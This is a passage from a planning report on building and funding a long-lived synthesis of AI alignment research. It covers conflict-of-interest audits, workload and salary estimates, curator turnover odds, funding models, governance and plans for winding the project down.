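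Conflicts can influence which questions a synthesis covers as well as how it answers them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. Ties to technology companies were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The study could not show that company money caused this. It would still be sensible to apply the same rules to the people who choose an alignment synthesis's topics, since a company might rather have a topic left out than get a bad rating on it.

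### Checking what people declare

Many authors do not declare their ties to companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched public records for authors' links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They counted jobs, funding and joint work with company employees during the period for which each journal asks authors to declare interests. They found links for 49% of the papers they examined, but a reader could have identified a link from the paper itself in only 20%. Among the 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests, 42% had a link. The most common link was joint work, so these figures do not mean that half the authors were taking company money.

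A third of the papers' academic editors also had at least one link to the companies, and about 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named had a recent one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with ties had handled papers by their own recent co-authors, and found no such cases among independent editors.

A low number of declared conflicts is not very reassuring. *Conflicts of interest and industry funding declared in systematic reviews* found that authors declared personal financial conflicts in 50% of Cochrane reviews from 2019, compared with 16% of reviews in other journals. Cochrane's authors may really have had more conflicts, but it is at least as likely that Cochrane asked more thorough questions.

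*Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate* offers a practical way to audit conflict-of-interest declarations. Two people independently searched for each review author's ties on the author's own website and in papers the author had published within three years of the review. The papers mostly confirmed what the websites showed, but in a few cases they were essential. Common names made the search harder, and there was little information about people early in their careers.

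An alignment synthesis could run this audit every year for all of its curators. If two searchers each spent an hour on each of 30 curators, the audit would take 60 hours. Cochrane audits its library every three years, which would be too infrequent for a synthesis that revises some topics every quarter.

Public searches will still miss a lot. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared editors' CVs with public data, the public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Curators should therefore submit a full CV that lists every source of funding, and the synthesis should publish the relevant parts.

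Three people from outside the organisation with no ties to an AI company or a major funder of the synthesis could decide disputed cases. They would need a deadline, perhaps two weeks, because work on a topic might have to wait for their decision. As at Cochrane, each person affected could appeal once.

If the auditors find a conflict after publication, it should be handled like any other error that affects a conclusion, except that someone without the conflict should redo the ratings. An honest mistake need not have any other consequence. Cochrane treats deliberate concealment as scientific misconduct. A curator of an alignment synthesis who deliberately conceals a conflict should be removed, and the reason should be published in the synthesis's corrections log.

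## What staff, money and governance would it need?

A synthesis of ten alignment questions would need about three full-time posts and cost roughly £230,000 to £450,000 a year. Covering 40 questions would cost about twice as much. These figures depend on several guesses, but the number of new papers affects them less than one might expect, because curators would spend most of their time extracting results and revising conclusions.

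### How many papers there are

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify papers from ten leading AI conferences. Of the 20,160 papers accepted in 2025, 6.4%, or roughly 1,290, were about safety. ETO's *AI safety* page, from a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 9,400 articles a year worldwide. The editors of The Guardrail (2026), a weekly digest, went through between 856 and 978 papers a week in March 2026 to pick ten, a rate of about 48,000 a year.

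None of these figures is a count of alignment research. Silva's leaves out preprints and forum posts, and the other two probably include a lot of work that has little to do with alignment. The field is also growing. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, and just two of them accepted 999 in 2026. Growth in preprints may slow, because in October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month.

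Suppose searches for a 40-question synthesis return 12,000 records a year, and curators read 1,200 in full and find 600 eligible studies, or 15 per question. Fifteen seems plausible, since the 2025 Shallow Review listed 17 outputs on monitoring models' written reasoning, 13 on tests of deception and seven on tests of scheming. A small version with ten questions would have a quarter as many records, full-text readings and eligible studies.

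### How long the work takes

Nobody seems to have timed these tasks on alignment papers, but reviewers in other fields have timed most of them. *Reducing waste in collection of quality-of-life data through better reporting* (McCreanor, Lum and colleagues, 2022) assumes that one person can screen 120 to 308 abstracts an hour. *Resource use during systematic review production varies widely* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Ellen and colleagues, 2021) gathered timings from 32 studies. Finding a full text took about four minutes and screening it took five. Extracting data from one study took 172 minutes if two people worked independently, or 107 if one person did it and another checked. The slowest appraisal method took 48 minutes, including time to agree on a rating.

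The estimates below use the slower screening rate, two screeners, double extraction and 48 minutes for appraisal. They also assume two hours of searching a month for each question. Millard and colleagues report that information specialists in Cochrane's pilots spent half an hour to six hours a month. Each revision takes 32 hours, and the earlier update schedule implies 65 revisions a year for the full version and about 18 for the small one. The hours for audit and corrections are guesses. *R/predict.time.R* (2022), part of a planning tool for reviewers, adds 19% for administration.

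For the AI-assisted version, suppose that a model replaces one of the two screeners, halves the time spent on searching and cuts extraction to 65 minutes a study. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, extraction took 64.5 minutes per article when a person checked the model's work, compared with about 240 without AI. The 41-minute saving that Gartlehner and colleagues found would similarly reduce the 107-minute method to 66. Savings may be smaller in practice, since a randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a reduction of about 23% that could have been due to chance.

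Revisions fall to 24 hours each, which is another guess. Appraisal takes as long as before, because AI has not proved reliable at it, and the audit takes longer because there is more machine-written text to check.

| Hours a year | Small, no AI | Small, with AI | Full, no AI | Full, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 240 | 120 | 960 | 480 |
| Screening abstracts | 50 | 25 | 200 | 100 |
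| Finding and screening full texts | 70 | 25 | 280 | 100 |
| Extraction | 430 | 160 | 1,720 | 650 |
| Appraisal | 120 | 120 | 480 | 480 |
| Revisions | 580 | 430 | 2,080 | 1,560 |
| Corrections and triggered checks | 150 | 150 | 600 | 600 |
| Audit | 250 | 350 | 350 | 500 |
| Administration | 360 | 260 | 1,270 | 850 |
| Total | 2,250 | 1,640 | 7,940 | 5,320 |
| Full-time posts, at 1,650 hours each | 1.4 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
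| Posts including management and software | 2.4 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The last row adds one post to the small version and two to the full one, split equally between management and software.

AI cuts the hours by only about 30%, because it does little for appraisal, corrections or administration. The number of papers also has a small effect. If the search returned The Guardrail's 48,000 records instead of 12,000, two people would need another 600 hours to screen them, which is less than half a post. The hours assumed for extraction, appraisal and revisions matter more. Halving or doubling them gives a range of 1.7 to 2.5 posts for the small version with AI, and 4.3 to 7.2 for the full one.

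These hours cover only upkeep, and writing the first version of each page takes much longer than revising it. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues describe a simulation in which the average systematic review took 881 hours, with a range of 243 to 1,752. SEI, an environmental research institute, reports that reviews in its field take an average of 164 working days, or about 1,300 hours. But a team with good automation tools finished a review of eight publications in 61 hours.

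Ten first versions, at 243 to 881 hours each, would take one person between one and a half and five years. A new team would do better to start with three or four questions and add the rest over several years.

### Posts and salaries

The managing editor runs the schedule, recruits editors and deals with funders. An information specialist designs the searches, organises screening and extraction, and keeps the provenance record. An engineer maintains the database, the website and the AI tools. The auditor draws the random samples and runs independent searches, and so should not also enter data.

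Topic editors rate the studies and write the conclusions. They would be researchers with other jobs, serving fixed terms and paid for their time. If ten people each helped edit two topics in the small version, appraisal and revisions would take each person about 55 hours a year.

Cochrane's job adverts are a reasonable guide to salaries. In 2026 it advertised for a Managing Editor at £42,000 and an Information and Data Curation Specialist at £40,000. In 2024 it advertised for a Methods Implementation Editor, the nearest match for an auditor or topic editor, at £45,000. The engineer's £60,000 is an assumption. The totals add 30% for the other costs of employing people, the rate McCreanor and colleagues used, and then 20% for AI models, hosting, travel and legal advice.

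| Role | Salary | Small version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing editor | £42,000 | 1 | 2, including a deputy |
| Information specialist | £40,000 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Engineer | £60,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Auditor | £45,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Topic editors, combined | £45,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total posts | | 3.25 | 6.5 |
| Yearly cost at these salaries | | £230,000 | £460,000 |
| Yearly cost at double these salaries | | £450,000 | £920,000 |

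The higher figures allow for AI companies competing for the same people. Even in medical publishing, Redwood Publishing Recruitment's *Managing Editor* advert offered £60,000 to £65,000 for a post in London. Without AI, the small version would cost about £250,000 to £500,000 and the full one £560,000 to £1.1 million.

Senior managers would add a lot to these totals. Cochrane advertised for a chief operating officer (COO) in 2026 at about £130,000, nearly as much as the small team's combined salaries of £146,000. A team this size should be able to manage without a COO.

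Both plans include more posts than the hours of AI-assisted work require. Staff would use the spare time to write about new topics at first, and later to cover for people who are ill or have left. If a funder paid for only the two posts that the small version's workload requires, the work would stop whenever either person left.

### Replacing people

Each topic needs two editors and a deputy. Suppose each editor has a 25% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that both editors of one topic leave that year is about 6%, but the chance that at least one topic loses both is 48% across ten topics with different editors, and 92% across 40. If every topic also has a deputy, the chance that at least one topic loses all three people is 15% across ten topics and 47% across 40. The deputy could be an editor of a neighbouring topic who reads each revision and knows where everything is kept.

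The editors should write down the search terms, the inclusion rules and why they included or excluded each borderline study. The organisation should own every account, including the domain name, mailing list, database and code, and at least two people should have access to each one. Once a year, the deputy could revise the synthesis without help from the editors. Anything the deputy has to ask about is probably missing from the written procedures.

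Each topic could have two editors serving three-year terms, renewable once, that end in different years. A departing editor would work alongside the new one for one revision.

An organisation without staff may leave little for a successor to inherit. When Ozzie Gooen announced that he was leaving QURI, the nonprofit behind the Longterm Wiki, a reader offered to take it over. Gooen replied that there was not much to take over, because QURI had no staff and little intellectual property. He wasn't sure that working inside QURI would be better than starting a new organisation.

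### The chance of lasting five years

Suppose again that each curator has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, and that each grant has a 15% chance of ending. The synthesis replaces any lost curator or funder within a year, so it starts every year at full strength. It keeps going as long as at least one curator and one funder remain. With *c* curators and *f* funders, its chance of getting through one year is:

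(1 − 0.25^*c*) × (1 − 0.15^*f*)

Raising this to the fifth power gives the chance of five unbroken years.

| Arrangement | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| One curator, one grant | 64% | 11% |
| One curator, two funders | 73% | 21% |
| Three curators, one grant | 84% | 41% |
| Three curators, two funders | 96% | 82% |

At first, adding curators reduces the risk that the syntheses will stop more than adding a second funder does. Once there are three curators, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from relying on a single grant.

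A reserve can give much of the protection that a second funder would. If three curators on one grant had enough savings to run for a year, they could survive losing the grant once in the five years. Their chance of lasting would rise from 41% to 77%.

These figures are illustrations, and the 25% and 15% are guesses. The weakest assumption is that people and funders leave independently. An AI company could easily hire two of the curators in the same month, or two might resign together after a dispute. Funders also copy one another and react to the same events. If the second funder always left when the first did, the 82% would fall back to 41%. Separately, a 5% chance each year of an event that ended the whole project, such as the host closing, would lower the 82% to 64%.

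The calculation also assumes that either funder could pay for everything, but the conflict-of-interest rules described earlier limit any one funder to half the budget after three years. If two funders each paid half of the £230,000 annual budget and one left, the remaining £115,000 would pay for a managing editor and most of an information specialist's salary, enough to keep only a few topics current. The project therefore needs a reserve even with two funders. A reserve of £230,000 would replace the lost funding for two years.

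### Ways to pay

| Source | Stability | Independence | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Poor beyond the current term | Good with several funders | Yes |
| Government contract | Good during the term, but officials can let it lapse | Weak on national AI companies | Usually |
| Endowment | Good, though markets can fall | Very good | Yes |
| Institutional membership | Fair | Good if there are many members | Yes, but non-members can free-ride |
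| Levy on research grants | Rises and falls with the field's funding | Poor while one funder dominates | Yes |
| Paid data services | Fair once there are customers | Poor if AI companies are the main customers | Partial |

An endowment is the best of these if somebody will provide it. At a 4% withdrawal rate, the small version would need £5.75 million at the lower salaries and £11.25 million at the higher ones. That is several times what libraries gave the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but about 2% to 4% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. A donor could also no longer threaten the curators with non-renewal. However, an endowed team could carry on after people stopped finding it useful, so the terms of the gift might let an outside panel redirect the money after a bad review.

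A levy on grants would spread the cost more fairly. Earlier estimates imply that the main foundations and funds gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025. If they set aside 0.1% of every grant, they would raise about $570,000, enough for most of the small version's cost range. But about 70% of that would come from Coefficient Giving, so a levy would provide little more independence than an ordinary grant.

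Funding the synthesis through membership would be difficult because the field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 620 full-time technical posts worldwide. Their employers would have to pay about £370 per person each year to raise £230,000. Many of these people probably work for AI companies, whose money the synthesis team would refuse. The other employers would then have to pay much more or wait for somebody else to pay.

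Selling data has a similar problem, since AI companies would be the most obvious customers. Selling also costs money. Cochrane advertised for a *Commercial Sales Lead* at £48,000 plus a bonus. With employment costs, the first £62,000 of sales would go to employing one such person.

A new team would probably have to begin with grants. It could ask two foundations for four or five years of funding each, with different end dates, and save part of the money for the reserve. Membership fees and government money could be useful additions later. Several years of reliable updates should make it easier to ask for an endowment.

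### Where to put it

A university can provide payroll, a library and people who know the subject, but it can also stop a project from raising money. Oxford was apparently preventing its Future of Humanity Institute from doing so in 2021, and the institute closed in 2024. Before accepting a university host, the curators should get a written right to leave with the project's name, its data and any unspent grants.

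Learned societies have the best record of running services like this in other fields, but alignment does not seem to have a society with the staff or income to do it. A government institute could pay salaries steadily, but its curators would be assessing companies that the government might want to promote or buy from. A consortium would share the cost among several institutions. They would all have to agree on changes, though, which could take too long for a team that revises pages every three months.

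A small team that set up a new charity could write its own rules, but would have to spend time on accounts and employment law. A fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and contracts for a project, could take on some of this work. Rethink Priorities became QURI's fiscal sponsor in 2023. Starting with a sponsor seems best, provided the agreement lets the project move to another one. The team could set up its own charity once it had regular income.

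A board of seven would be large enough. Topic editors and regular contributors could elect three trustees, who would appoint the other four for their experience of finance, law or systematic reviewing. Each trustee would serve at most two three-year terms, and no more than three should leave in any year. The board would choose the managing editor and approve the list of topics, but it should not be able to change a rating. The auditor should report to the board, because the managing editor has an interest in a low error rate. The managing editor doesn't need a term limit, since the board can appoint a replacement.

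The second host for the data should be an institution, such as a university library, that is in a different country from the first host and has a different main funder. It would receive a full copy every three months, including the code, prompts and provenance records. Once a year, someone there should try to rebuild the website from the copy, because an untested backup may be missing something.

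### Closing it properly

The board should aim for a reserve of 12 months' spending and decide in advance what happens as it runs down:

1. When only six months' money is left and no funder has signed a new agreement, the team stops adding topics and tells readers why.
2. At five months, the board invites other organisations to take over the synthesis and gives them 60 days to reply.
3. At three months, if nobody suitable has come forward, the editors stop routine revisions. They correct known errors and put a retirement notice on every page.
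4. Before the last staff leave, the second host publishes the final copy and takes control of the domain name.

The last three months would cost about £57,000 at the small version's lower salaries. The board should keep this amount separate from the rest of the reserve, so that managers cannot spend it while hoping for another grant. Any successor should get the remaining money along with the data.

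### Would several syntheses be better?

Two competing syntheses would make mistakes easier to notice. If they reached different conclusions about the same training method, readers would know that the answer depended on somebody's judgement. With only one, a curator's mistake could become what everyone in the field believes. Competition can also improve the service, as it did when Zentralblatt overtook the Jahrbuch. A second synthesis also protects the field if the first one's owner comes under political pressure.

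Two complete teams would cost twice as much as one, which may be unrealistic before anyone has funded the first. The teams could instead share searches, screening and extracted data, and rate the studies separately. On the estimates above, a second small team that reused the first team's data would save about a quarter of its AI-assisted hours. But it would also miss any studies the first team missed, so it should still run a few searches of its own.

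Cheap individual projects are a stronger challenge to the whole plan. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a forum user called Corm, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Corm, a former financial trader who was new to AI safety, built it in about a month alongside another project. Claude first found about 350 papers. Corm then collected around 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and Claude read and summarised the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The small version's yearly budget would cover about 50 months of such work at a managing editor's salary.

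Individual projects could also be more durable as a group than each is alone. A project with one curator and one grant has an 11% chance of lasting five years, but the chance that at least one of ten such projects lasts that long is 67%. That again assumes that failures are independent, and many of the ten would probably depend on the same funder. Readers would also have to work out which project was still reliable, and switch to another when it stopped.

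Corm's database is useful for finding papers, but it doesn't synthesise their findings. Corm warns that it under-represents blog posts and favours papers connected with the original 350, and advises readers not to rely much on Claude's scores for novelty and usefulness. Finding and screening papers accounts for only about a fifth of the hours in the estimate that assumes no AI, and individuals can now do that part cheaply. Checking results and keeping the conclusions current for years is harder.

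A funder could test whether an institution is worth the extra money by giving five people small grants to each cover the same three questions, and paying a small team to do the same. After 18 months, an outside auditor would count the errors and missed studies in each version and check which versions were still up to date. If one of the individuals did as well as the team, the funder could support several individuals and pay separately for a shared archive and audit.
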